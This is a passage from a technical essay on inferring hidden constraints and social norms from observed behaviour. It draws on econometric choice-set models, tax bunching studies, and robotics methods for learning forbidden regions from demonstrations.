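Now compare how plan $j$ responds to the price of plan 0 with how plan 0 responds to the price of plan $j$. The starred shares respond symmetrically, so those parts cancel and leave

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j} = \mu'(p_0)\, s_j^* = \frac{\mu'(p_0)}{\mu(p_0)}\, s_j.$$

The observer can measure everything here except $\mu'/\mu$, the proportional change in the chance of looking, so he can solve for it. Suppose a rival plan has 10% of the market. Raising the current plan's price by \$10 adds 0.3 percentage points to the rival's share, but raising the rival's price by \$10 adds only 0.1 points to the current plan's share. The gap of 0.2 points is 2% of the rival's share, so the rise in the current plan's price made customers about 2% more likely to look. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl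 recover the chance itself from these changes by assuming that everyone would look if the current plan became expensive enough, and working backwards from that point. They prove similar results for people who notice each option separately, with a chance that depends on that option's own price.

They tested the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from varying subsets of ten goods from the university bookstore. The students knew they would receive one of their choices, so they had a reason to choose carefully. Expensive goods appeared in the subsets more often. Assuming that all ten goods were always available gave an estimated effect of price on the students' tastes of −0.05, compared with −0.17 using the actual subsets. The new method, which also did not use the actual subsets, gave −0.16 or −0.20, depending on how they fitted it. It also estimated the effect of price on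 a good's chance of being on offer as 0.13 or 0.14, close to the 0.15 the experimenters had set. These subsets were real limits on what the students could pick, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can recover constraints as well as inattention.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied 79,286 people with prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the American public health programme for the elderly. Almost 94% of them kept their plan from the year before. If they had all considered every plan, switching would have to cost them the equivalent of \$1,224 to explain why so few switched. Under the model with hidden sets, the estimated cost was \$287, and only an estimated 15% of them looked beyond their current plan in a given year. The distinction affects policy because moving people automatically to cheaper plans helps those who weren't looking, but people who dislike change would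 have the trouble of adjusting or switch back.

The method can't detect the simplest kind of norm because, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note, responses stay symmetric if people's chances of considering an option don't depend on its characteristics. For example, a vegetarian who won't buy meat at any price creates no asymmetry, while someone who considers meat only when the vegetables are bad enough does.

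### Repeated choices by the same person

Watching the same walkers for a second day would help distinguish the two explanations for the park. If each person's choices are independent from day to day, and everyone is allowed to use the park and picks it 40% of the time, 16% of people will use it on both days. If only half are allowed to use it and they pick it 80% of the time, also independently, the figure is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8$, or 32%.

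Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, generalize this idea. They show that an observer can recover both the distribution of admissible sets and the choices people make from each set, under these conditions:

- He sees at least three choices by each person, and her admissible set stays the same throughout.
- Given that set and her recorded circumstances, what she wants on one occasion is independent of what she wants on another.
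- She has some chance of choosing every option in her set.
- The sets produce sufficiently distinct patterns of choice, so that no pattern is a combination of the others.

Counting unknowns shows why three choices matter. Suppose there are two groups of walkers and two routes, and the observer doesn't know how large the groups are or how often either group takes the park on each day. Over two days he has five unknowns but only three independent shares to work with. Over three days he has seven of each. (In the park example two days are enough, because we know that one group never goes in.)

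The last condition is easier to meet if people have made many choices or if only a few admissible sets occur in the population. The sets might be nested, for instance, with each stricter set inside a looser one. Some norms have this structure. For example, vegetarians can eat every dish that vegans can. Aguiar and Kashaev applied their method to American households' breakfast cereal purchases, recorded roughly weekly. They found that households' sets differed substantially and that ignoring this distorted estimates of how people respond to prices.

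The method has the advantage of allowing tastes to be related to constraints, which many other methods rule out. But its third condition assumes away the question that matters most for norms, which is whether the options a person never takes are forbidden, unnoticed or merely unpleasant. The method recovers only the options that a person would sometimes take, so if a woman may use the park but dislikes it so much that she never does, the observer will conclude that it isn't in her admissible set.

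### Factors that shift only availability or only taste

An *exclusion restriction* is an assumption that some factor affects one part of a problem and not another. Economists call a factor used this way an *instrument*. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, use two instruments to study kidney dialysis in California. One affects whether a clinic will accept a patient but not how much she wants to go there, and the other does the reverse.

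Dialysis suits this approach well. Patients typically spend several hours at a clinic three times a week, so they care a great deal about distance. Each machine treats one patient at a time, so a full clinic may turn people away. Agarwal and Somaini use the distance from a patient's home to a clinic as the factor that shifts her preferences. As the factor that shifts availability, they use the difference between the number of patients the clinic had when she started dialysis and the number it would normally have had then.

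A simple case with one clinic and invented numbers shows how the two factors work together. Here is the share of patients who end up at the clinic:

| | Clinic quiet | Clinic busy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient lives nearby | 70% | 40% |
| Patient lives far away | 50% | 30% |

When the clinic is quiet, distance reduces the share of patients who go there by 20 points. The clinic would accept these patients, but they would go only if they lived nearby. When it is busy, distance reduces the share by only 10 points. The 10-point difference consists of patients who want to go only if they live nearby and whom the clinic accepts only when it is quiet. The observer can repeat this subtraction over many small steps in distance and crowding to work out how strongly patients want each clinic, how readily it accepts them, and how the two are related.

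Agarwal and Somaini also prove that observers need both factors unless they restrict the model in some other way. Without a factor that shifts availability, a different combination of tastes and admissible sets can produce exactly the same shares, even if distances vary without limit. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl avoid this problem by assuming particular models of how the sets form. They also assume that an extra dollar matters equally whichever option it applies to. Agarwal and Somaini drop that assumption, so in their model asymmetric responses could come from taste. In machine learning, watching people do different tasks supplies a factor that changes what they want without changing the rule, and a known reward makes up for the lack of a factor that shifts availability.

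Agarwal and Somaini's data cover more than 40,000 patients who started dialysis between 2015 and 2018 at about 550 clinics. Each patient above a clinic's normal number lengthened the time until its next new patient by about 1.6%, and people travelled further when nearby clinics were crowded. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that a patient's first-choice clinic would accept her only 59.1% of the time. An analyst who ignored this would conclude that the largest clinics are the most desirable, even though some of their patients would have preferred a clinic that would not accept them. The estimates don't show why a clinic was unavailable.

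The estimated effect of crowding depended on how it was measured. When the researchers used the number of patients at a clinic and compared each clinic only with itself over the whole period, fuller clinics were slightly *more* likely to take someone new, because expanding clinics both have more patients and accept more. Fuller clinics were less likely to take new patients, as expected, only when the researchers compared each clinic with its own recent trend. Patients' dislike of crowds is an unlikely explanation for this effect. A clinic's excess over its trend in one year barely predicts its excess in the next (the correlation is 0.06), so someone choosing where to spend years of treatment has little reason to care about it.

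### Bounds from a minimum number of options

If no suitable factor exists, the observer can assume less and accept a range of answers. For example, Barseghyan and colleagues assume a minimum size for the admissible set but otherwise let it depend on a person's tastes in any way.

Suppose there are five dishes at lunch, and each diner may eat at least four of them. At most one dish is missing from her admissible set, so she orders her favourite or, if that is the missing dish, her second favourite. If the minimum were three dishes, she would order one of her top three. In general, if at least $\kappa$ of $n$ options are admissible, she chooses one of her best $n - \kappa + 1$.

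This tells the observer little about one diner, but it can rule out theories about a population. Anyone whose top two dishes are soup and salad must order soup or salad. More generally, for any group of dishes $K$,

$$P(\text{choice is in } K) \ \ge\ P(\text{top } n - \kappa + 1 \text{ dishes are all in } K).$$

Suppose a theory of tastes implies that soup and salad are the top two dishes for 60% of diners. If only 50% order either one, the theory is wrong, whichever one dish was missing from each diner's menu. Barseghyan and colleagues keep every theory of tastes that satisfies all inequalities of this kind.

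Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to the deductibles that households chose for car insurance, meaning the part of a claim that the household pays. Insurers may have quoted different deductibles to different households, and some households may have ruled out a high one because they couldn't have paid it. Earlier studies that ignored such limits often produced implausibly high estimates of risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues could explain the choices with low risk aversion, and at least a quarter of the households were close to indifferent to risk. But this explanation required more than three in four households to have been choosing from less than the full menu. So even a very weak assumption can be enough to show that hidden constraints are common, though not which options they removed.

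With norms, it is often unclear what minimum to assume, since a fast-day rule might leave one dish out of five. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) use a method that allows sets of any size but requires the menu to vary. They assume that removing an option from the menu never makes a person less likely to consider a set that didn't contain it. Suppose a guest takes tea on 60% of evenings when juice is also on offer, but on only 40% when it isn't. Removing the juice can't have reduced her chance of considering any set without juice, so on some evenings she must have considered both drinks and taken tea, which means she prefers tea to juice. This method extends the attention filter to people whose attention varies from day to day, and like the filter it usually reveals only part of a person's ranking.

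### Looking for events that switch a norm on or off

Agarwal and Somaini's approach seems the most promising for norms, because the observer doesn't have to know what the norm forbids or assume that an option someone never takes is forbidden. He needs an event that changes whether the norm applies but not what people want. For example, suppose 50% of diners eat the last apple when they are alone and 10% do in company. If company doesn't affect their appetites, at least 40% of diners want the apple but leave it because of the other guests.

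It is easy to think of events like this and hard to defend them:

| Event | Why it might isolate the norm | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule | the observer can compare the same people before and after | attitudes that led to the rule, fear of a fine, beliefs about danger |
| A border | similar people live under different rules | who chooses to live there, prices, what the shops stock |
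| A different audience | the same person faces the same options | mood, appetite, the pleasure of being admired |

Suppose a council closes a park at night after a robbery. Fewer people walk through it afterwards, but many of those who stopped would have done so anyway once they heard about the robbery. People may also learn from the closure that the park is dangerous, just as Sen's guest learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine. If the council enforces the closure with a small fine, some people may treat the fine as the price of walking through.

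Economists have the same trouble with more mundane factors. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl point out that advertising may make people want a product, though many studies assume it only tells them that the product exists. They tested and rejected several exclusion restrictions that earlier researchers had used for Medicare plans, including the assumption that age affects attention but not taste. The models that relied on these restrictions still produced similar estimates of how often people paid attention. A false exclusion restriction may therefore do little harm, but the observer can't assume this in advance.

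Norms are a further difficulty because they partly work by changing what people want. A diner may leave the last apple because she doesn't consider taking it an option, or because she enjoys looking generous. An audience affects both, so comparing how she eats alone and in company can't separate them. If she has followed the rule since childhood, she may also follow it when nobody is watching. The observer would then see no difference and might wrongly conclude that she has no such norm.

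The dialysis study suggests looking for brief and fairly arbitrary changes. Suppose a firm suspends its dress code for a week in teams chosen by lottery. The lottery makes it unlikely that the chosen teams already had different tastes, and a week is probably too short for tastes to change much. If people dress down that week and return to suits afterwards, we can reasonably infer that the code was restraining them. If they keep wearing suits, the inference is weaker. They may like suits, an informal norm may still restrain them, or they may not have wanted to buy new clothes for a single week.

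Factors that change what people want without changing the norm are easier to find. Prices, distances and the weather often work. They fail when a norm has exceptions for need, because the same factor can then also change what is allowed. For example, most people think it is fine to cut through a neighbour's garden to escape a fire.

Even an ideal event provides information only about the people whose behaviour it changes. If the council closes the park and the share of people who walk through it falls from 40% to 5%, the observer learns that the closure stopped 35% of all the people from walking there. The 60% who already took the canal still do, and he can't tell whether they would obey the rule or have even heard of it.

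## Only constraints that bind leave a trace

A constraint is *binding* if the agent would choose differently without it. The closed park was not binding for the walkers who already took the canal. Optimization theory provides a precise test for whether a constraint binds, and robotics researchers use it to infer constraints from behaviour.

### Shadow prices

Suppose an agent chooses $x$ to make $u(x)$ as large as possible, subject to $g(x) \le 0$. If $u$ and $g$ are reasonably well behaved, her best choice satisfies the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, or KKT conditions:

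$$u'(x) = \lambda\, g'(x), \qquad g(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(x) = 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the constraint's *multiplier*, or shadow price. It measures how fast her best result would improve if someone relaxed the constraint slightly. The last condition, *complementary slackness*, means that the multiplier can be positive only if she is at the limit.

Four drivers use a road with a hidden limit of 100 km/h, so $g(v) = v - 100$, where $v$ is a driver's speed. Each driver's utility falls with the square of the difference between her speed and her ideal speed $d$, so $u(v) = -(v - d)^2$. The first condition gives $\lambda = 2(d - v)$.

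| Ideal speed | Speed driven | Multiplier | What her speed shows, if the observer knows her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | the limit is at least 80 |
| 95 | 95 | 0 | the limit is at least 95 |
| 110 | 100 | 20 | the limit is 100 |
| 130 | 100 | 60 | the limit is 100 |

Raising the limit to 101 would reduce the last driver's loss from 900 to 841. That is a gain of 59, close to her multiplier of 60.

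The first two drivers show only that the limit is at least 95, and more drivers like them would add nothing. Observing either of the other two is enough to determine the limit exactly. The limit slows the driver who wants to go at 130 more than the one who wants to go at 110, but the speeds of both are equally informative about it.

A driver can also travel at the limit without being held back by it. If the limit is 100 and the driver's preferred speed is exactly 100, the multiplier on the limit is zero, and the driver would still travel at 100 without the limit.

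### When the ideals are unknown

Now suppose the observer sees only the speeds 80, 95, 100 and 100. Any limit of 100 or more fits, because each driver might be driving at the speed she likes. To conclude that the limit is 100, he needs evidence that someone driving at 100 wanted to go faster.

One source of evidence is a change in what the drivers want. If they are all late for work and their ideal speeds rise by 10, the first driver speeds up from 80 to 90, but the second goes only from 95 to 100 and the last two don't speed up at all. The observer can infer a limit from this without knowing anyone's ideal speed, as long as being late doesn't also change what the rule allows.

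With enough drivers, he can also look for a cluster at one speed. If ideal speeds vary smoothly across the population, very few people should want to drive at exactly 100, so a large group at that speed suggests that something kept them from going faster.

### Reading a limit from a spike

Economists call such a pile-up *bunching*, and they have studied it mostly in tax data. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for it at incomes where the US tax rate changes. If the rate rises at a certain income, people who would otherwise have earned slightly more have a reason to stop there. The usual method has four steps:

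1. Plot how many people have each income, and find the spike at the threshold.
2. Leave out a range around the spike and fit a smooth curve to the rest.
3. Count the people in the spike beyond what the curve predicts.
4. Use that number to calculate how strongly people respond to the tax.

Tax researchers know where the threshold is and want to measure the response to it. An observer looking for a hidden limit would instead use the spike to find the limit. He has to assume that the choices people would make without the limit are smoothly distributed. That may be wrong for speeds, since people like to set cruise control to round numbers.

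Measuring the response is harder. Suppose driving faster than 100 is allowed, but each km/h above 100 carries a penalty of $c$. A driver whose ideal speed $d$ is above 100 then drives at $d - c/2$ or at 100, whichever is higher. Everyone with an ideal between 100 and $100 + c/2$ therefore drives at exactly 100.

Suppose 12% of drivers are in the spike. If 1% of drivers have an ideal speed in each 1 km/h step above 100, the spike contains everyone with an ideal between 100 and 112, so $c$ is 24. If 2% do, the spike contains only those with ideals between 100 and 106, so $c$ is 12. The observer can't tell which value is right, because he sees these drivers all travelling at the same speed.

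Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that this problem is general. They study the *elasticity* of taxable income, the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. For any smooth distribution of incomes with a spike where the tax rate rises, and any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences would produce exactly those incomes. Studying smaller changes in the tax rate doesn't help. If preferences vary continuously across people, the spike shows that the elasticity is above zero, but it shows nothing more without further assumptions about preferences.

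Fitting a curve fills the gap with an assumption about people whose preferences the data don't reveal. Blomquist and colleagues used the tax returns of American married couples from the 1960s to test how much this assumption matters. They looked at the income where the tax rate rose from zero to an average of 16%. Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.09 when they left out incomes within \$1,000 of this threshold, and 0.39 when they left out those within \$4,000. They then assumed only that the unseen density of preferences stays between its values at the two edges of the gap. Under that assumption, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14 with the narrower gap, and from 0 to 1.5 with the wider one.

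A threshold where the total tax jumps, called a *notch*, can provide more information. Nobody should choose an income just above a notch, since earning slightly less would leave them better off. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) shows that the width of this empty range, rather than the size of the spike, can identify the elasticity without any assumption about how preferences vary. Blomquist and colleagues accept this result for the standard utility function but doubt its practical value, because real data generally have no empty range above the notch.

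Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, suggests settling for a range of answers and using other data to check the assumption behind it. He assumes that the distribution has a regular shape, meaning that the logarithms of the share of people below each value and of the share above it are both concave. A researcher can test this on a comparison group that doesn't face the threshold, such as taxpayers before the threshold was introduced. Goff examined 27 published bunching studies and found that the assumption usually held. The failures were often small and occurred mainly where people were choosing something other than an amount of money, as drivers do when they choose a speed. For the hidden speed limit, the natural comparison is the same road before the limit existed.

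### Thresholds without a spike

Real drivers behave much less neatly than the four in the example. *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) analysed more than 150,000 German speeding tickets and 290,000 other speed measurements. German penalties rise in steps, and a survey of about 1,000 people showed that drivers know fairly well where the steps are. Slightly more people than expected drove just below some of the steps, but there was no bunching at the speed limit itself, so an observer looking for a spike there would not have found the limit.

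Finnish speeding fines give drivers a stronger incentive to bunch. A driver caught going up to 20 km/h over the speed limit pays a fixed fine of at most €200, but above that speed the fine depends on income and has no maximum. One ice hockey player paid about €120,000. In *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, Kaila (2026) found no bunching below the 20 km/h threshold, even among people with high incomes.

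Kaila attributes this at least partly to ignorance. Drivers just above the threshold received fines €200 larger on average and were 15% less likely to reoffend over the next six months. If they had already known about the jump and decided to risk it, they should have learned nothing new from the larger fine.

So the absence of a spike doesn't rule out a threshold. A threshold produces a spike only if people know about it, care about it and can control their behaviour precisely enough to stop there. Many of the German drivers exceed the legal limit, so a legal limit isn't always a hidden constraint in the sense used here.

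### Finding the constraint that explains a path

Robotics researchers usually assume that they know what the demonstrator wanted, so they can learn more from a single path than from a single speed. *Inverse optimal control* infers the optimization problem that such a path solves. Most early work used it to infer the objective, but some researchers now use it to infer constraints.

The driver whose ideal speed is 110 km/h is driving at 100, where her loss would fall by about 20 for each extra km/h, so something must be stopping her. If the observer proposes a limit of 105, she hasn't reached it, so her multiplier must be zero and the 20 remains unexplained. If he proposes 95, she is breaking the limit. A multiplier of 20 can account for her behaviour only if the limit is 100. The unexplained amount is the *KKT residual*, and a learner can search for the constraint that makes it smallest.

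Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, apply this to constraints with straight edges. If a robot moves on a flat floor, two different points where its path presses against a straight wall determine the wall's line. Their exact result requires as many independent points on each constraint as the robot's state has dimensions, and the observer must know where the constraint binds. Papadimitriou and Li call these strong assumptions. When the binding points are unknown, their algorithm alternates between estimating the multipliers for a proposed wall and improving the wall for those multipliers, until neither changes. The result may not be the best explanation, and the method can't find a wall that the robot never touches, because its multiplier is zero everywhere.

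### Better paths that the demonstrator didn't take

Another approach returns to the basic idea of inverse constraint learning, that any better path an optimal demonstrator could physically have followed must break the hidden constraint somewhere. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this into a method for mapping a forbidden region:

1. For each demonstration, generate many paths with the same start and goal that the robot could follow and that score better.
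2. Divide the space into cells. Every cell on a demonstrated path is permitted, and every better path contains at least one forbidden cell.
3. Take each remaining cell in turn, suppose that it is permitted, and check whether any map still satisfies all of these conditions. If none does, mark the cell as forbidden.

If a path better than the demonstrated one crosses two unvisited cells, we can infer only that at least one of them is forbidden. If another demonstration passes through one of the two, the other must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues generate many paths that differ from a demonstration over only a short stretch, because these contain fewer cells that might be forbidden.

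One example of the method uses a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, $2^{25}$ maps are possible, or about 34 million.

| Demonstrations | Maps left, using only the demonstrated paths | Maps left, also using better paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations leave eight cells unvisited, so the demonstrated paths alone are consistent with $2^8 = 256$ maps. The better paths that the agent did not take show that six of these cells are forbidden, along with at least one of the other two. No further task could settle which, because every better path that enters one of the two cells also enters another cell that might be forbidden.

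The third step is what makes the method cautious. A map that forbids every unvisited cell always satisfies the conditions, as the trivial constraint always does, but the method marks a cell only if *every* remaining map forbids it. Chou and colleagues prove that all the marked cells really are forbidden under these conditions:

- The observer knows how the demonstrator scores paths, how the robot can move and what other limits apply.
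- The demonstrations are optimal, or the observer knows how far from optimal they might be and counts only paths that are better by more than that margin.
- No cell is partly forbidden and partly permitted.
- When the computer reduces a continuous path to a list of points, the list includes a point in every cell that the path crosses.

If the last condition fails, a path might cross a forbidden cell between two recorded points, and the method could mark a permitted cell nearby as forbidden. The marked cells are then guaranteed only to be within some distance of the forbidden region. For a robot that moves in separate steps, it is enough for the forbidden region to be at least as thick as the longest step.

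The guarantee covers only what the method marks, which may be a small part of the forbidden region. Chou and colleagues prove that a robot moving in steps of at most $\Delta x$ can reveal only the outermost layer, to a depth of $\Delta x$. To show that a point is forbidden, the observer needs a better path on which every other point is permitted, so the robot must be able to reach that point from permitted ground in one step. With continuous paths, the observer can learn only the boundary. A robot that walks around a building reveals where some of the outer walls are, but not whether the courtyard is also off limits.

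The scoring rule also affects what a demonstration reveals. If the demonstrator wants the shortest path, a straight stretch reveals no constraint, because no path between its ends is shorter. Demonstrations with different starts and goals help because different parts of the constraint limit them.

Knowing the form of the constraint helps even more. In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05. An observer who knew that the constraint concerned steepness could recover the limit from a single path. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, extend the idea to regions built from simple shapes such as boxes. Their method classifies each point as certainly permitted, certainly forbidden or undecided, and can do this even for points no path has crossed. But the observer has to supply the maximum number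 of shapes. He can't infer it from demonstrations, because there may always be another forbidden box that nobody has yet had a reason to enter.

People rarely take the best possible path. To allow for this when learning from humans steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90% of the human's. They gave paths with costs closer to the human's a lower probability of being forbidden. Likelihood-based methods handle such errors more systematically.

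### Combining the two approaches

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the KKT conditions with a search for better paths in a method they call CF-KKT, where CF stands for "counterfactual". It doesn't require the observer to know what form the constraint takes:

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action.
2. Train a second network to score how forbidden each state is. On the demonstrations, penalize it for violating the KKT conditions, for marking the demonstrated states as forbidden, and for placing them too far inside the permitted region.
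3. Take stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations, add random changes to the actions, and use the first network to simulate where the robot would have gone.
4. Keep the simulated paths that score better than the demonstrator's own actions, and train the second network to mark them as forbidden.

The score in the last step includes an estimate of how much reward the robot could still earn from where it ends up. Otherwise a robot that gained speed by throwing itself forward would seem to have found a better path, even if it was about to fall over.

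Zhang and colleagues prove that a path that scores better than the demonstrator's must break the constraint if the demonstrator is optimal and both the simulation and the estimate of future reward are exact. If the path obeyed the constraint, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way and done better than she did. These conditions hold only approximately in practice, but 92% to 100% of the paths that the method kept did contain a real violation.

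The researchers tested the method in four simulated mazes and on five simulated walking robots. Their main comparison was ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint. In the mazes, they scored each method by dividing the area where the inferred and true forbidden regions overlap by the total area the two cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to the task. The researchers had every method mark 15% of the maze as forbidden, so these scores mostly reflect whether each method found the right place.

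For the walking robots, they used each learned constraint to train a new policy and counted how many steps out of 1,000 broke the real constraint. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Robot | What the hidden constraint limits | Violations with ICSDICE | Violations with CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
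| Half-cheetah | how far back it may go | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The first and last tasks are versions of the driver's problem because the robot earns reward for moving forward quickly and has a hidden speed limit. CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task, but results varied widely between runs, and the difference for the half-cheetah is well within that variation. On the walker, SMODICE had even fewer violations (37.6) but earned much less reward.

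CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 recorded steps, all of them permitted, whereas the other methods also used 200,000 steps that included violations. CF-KKT used those extra steps only to train its final policies.

The method needs both the simulated paths and the KKT conditions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on the simulated paths, it classified every step in a separate set of test recordings as forbidden, because nothing in its training marked the demonstrations as permitted. When they used only the KKT conditions, it classified too much as permitted on four of the five robots. For the ant with a speed limit, it classified 99% of the test steps as permitted, compared with 77% under the true constraint. With both parts, the figure was 68%.

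The method still depends heavily on the reward. Replacing the true reward with a learned approximation raised violations for the half-cheetah from 54 to 134. Training the approximation to match how the true reward changes from state to state brought them down to 51, but this requires knowing the true reward.

It also depends on the learned model of how the robot moves, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. The model is trained only on permitted behaviour but must predict the results of forbidden behaviour. Suppose the training data show a car driving only at speeds up to 100. If the model wrongly predicts that the car would skid at 110, driving faster won't look like an improvement, and the learner will find no sign of a speed limit. If the model wrongly predicts that the car could take a sharp corner at 90, the learner will infer a rule against it, when the driver slowed down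 only to stay on the road.

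## Inferring the most likely constraint from demonstrations

A driver who takes a route one minute slower than the best one may not have looked for anything better, but if her route is twenty minutes slower, it is more likely that something stopped her from taking the best one. Methods that search for better paths need some way to tell these cases apart, such as the 10% margin that Chou and colleagues allowed for human drivers. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead uses probability, ranking possible constraints by how likely each one makes the demonstrations. Much of the later work on inverse constraint learning builds on this method.

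### Agents who are only roughly optimal

Their model of the demonstrator comes from a 2008 paper by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. If a path $\xi$ earns total reward $R(\xi)$, the agent takes it with probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

where the sum runs over every path the agent could physically take. The number $\beta$ measures how closely the agent sticks to maximizing reward. At zero it picks paths at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect optimizer. Scobee and Sastry fold $\beta$ into the reward, so that each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

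Researchers call this the *maximum-entropy* model because it is the most spread-out distribution that gives the agent a particular average reward. It has the same form as the logit model from econometrics, with whole paths as the options.

### Which constraint makes the record most likely

A hidden constraint $C$ removes some of the paths. The rest keep their relative odds but now share all the probability, so $Z$ shrinks to a smaller sum $Z(C)$ over the permitted paths only. If $N$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_N$ make up the record $D$, then

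$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^N e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

as long as $C$ permits all of them. If it forbids even one, the probability is zero.

The observer knows the reward and has already seen the demonstrations, so the product is the same for every constraint that permits them. Only $Z(C)$ can change. Let $m(C)$ be the probability that an unconstrained agent would have taken a path that $C$ forbids. Then $Z(C) = Z\,(1 - m(C))$, and so

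$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{P(D \mid \text{no constraint})}{(1 - m(C))^N}.$$

The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the largest share of expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. If the observer thought all constraints equally probable beforehand, this constraint is also the most probable one given the demonstrations.

Econometricians cancel these same denominators when they difference out a hidden choice set. Scobee and Sastry assume a known reward, so they can use the denominators to infer the constraint.

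### Three routes, ten walks

Suppose a walker can choose between three routes with rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and takes the −2 route ten times in a row.

| Constraint | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Chance of ten walks on route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | less than 1 in a million |
| Route 3 banned | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 2 in a million |
| Route 1 banned | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 4.4% |
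| Routes 1 and 3 banned | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Banning route 1 makes the record more than 50,000 times as likely, because an unconstrained walker would usually have taken that route. Banning route 3 as well multiplies the likelihood by another 23. The trivial constraint makes the record most likely, and Scobee and Sastry point out that it always will if the learner may choose any constraint.

### Adding one ban at a time

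One remedy is to consider only a short list of plausible constraints. Another is to subtract a penalty for each thing the constraint forbids, but then the learner has to compare every combination of bans, and a grid of 81 cells has about $2 \times 10^{24}$ possible sets of forbidden cells. Scobee and Sastry instead build the constraint from simple bans, each on a single state, action or feature, such as wet ground.

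1. Start with no bans.
2. For each ban that no demonstration breaks, calculate the share of expected paths that it would remove.
3. Add the ban that removes the largest share.
4. Recalculate the expected paths and repeat, until the best remaining ban improves the fit too little.

The second step counts each path once, so a path that crosses a puddle five times counts the same as one that crosses it once.

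This algorithm is *greedy*. It takes the largest immediate gain at each step, so it can miss a better combination. Suppose a ban on diagonal moves would remove 50% of expected paths. Closing either one of two bridges would remove 40%, no path uses both bridges, and the diagonal paths are split evenly between them. The algorithm bans diagonal moves first, then closes one bridge, which removes another 15% for a total of 65%, whereas closing both bridges would have removed 80%.

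The loss has a limit. Scobee and Sastry show that choosing bans this way is an instance of a well-studied problem, maximum coverage, and borrow its guarantee. If $\hat{C}_i$ is the greedy choice after $i$ rounds and $C_i^*$ is the best possible set of $i$ bans, then

$$m(\hat{C}_i) \ \ge\ \left(1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i\right) m(C_i^*).$$

The guaranteed fraction is 100% for one ban and 75% for two, and it never falls below about 63%. The guarantee is about how much expected behaviour the bans remove, so it doesn't ensure that any of them are real.

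### When to stop

The stopping rule uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the demonstrations:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{\xi} P_D(\xi) \ln \frac{P_D(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)},$$

where $P_D(\xi)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow path $\xi$ and $P_C(\xi)$ is the share the model predicts. The algorithm stops when the next ban would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold.

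The walker always takes route 2, so the divergence is $-\ln P_C(\text{route 2})$. It is 1.41 with no bans, 0.31 with route 1 banned, and 0 with route 3 banned too. The first ban therefore lowers the divergence by about 1.09 and the second by about 0.31. The algorithm stops after the first ban if the threshold is 0.5, but adds the second if the threshold is 0.1. If the real rule bans only route 1, the second ban is spurious.

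A ban that removes a share $m$ of the currently expected paths reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1 - m)$. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner accepts any ban that removes more than about 9.5% of them; with a threshold of 0.5, the ban must remove more than 39%. At the start, route 3 accounts for only 9% of expected walks, too little for even the lower threshold. Once the learner has correctly banned route 1, route 3's share rises to 27%, so a learner using the lower threshold can go on to ban route 3 by mistake.

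Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the probability of a whole record shrinks with every one added. As a result, the formula treats one walk along route 2 the same as a thousand. If only route 1 were closed, a single walk would have a 73% chance of following route 2, so observing one is almost no evidence about route 3. A thousand in a row would be overwhelming evidence that route 3 is closed too, if the model is right. Yet the method reaches the same conclusion in both cases, banning route 3 with the lower threshold and leaving it open with the higher one. More walks help mainly because one of them may use route 3, which proves that it is open.

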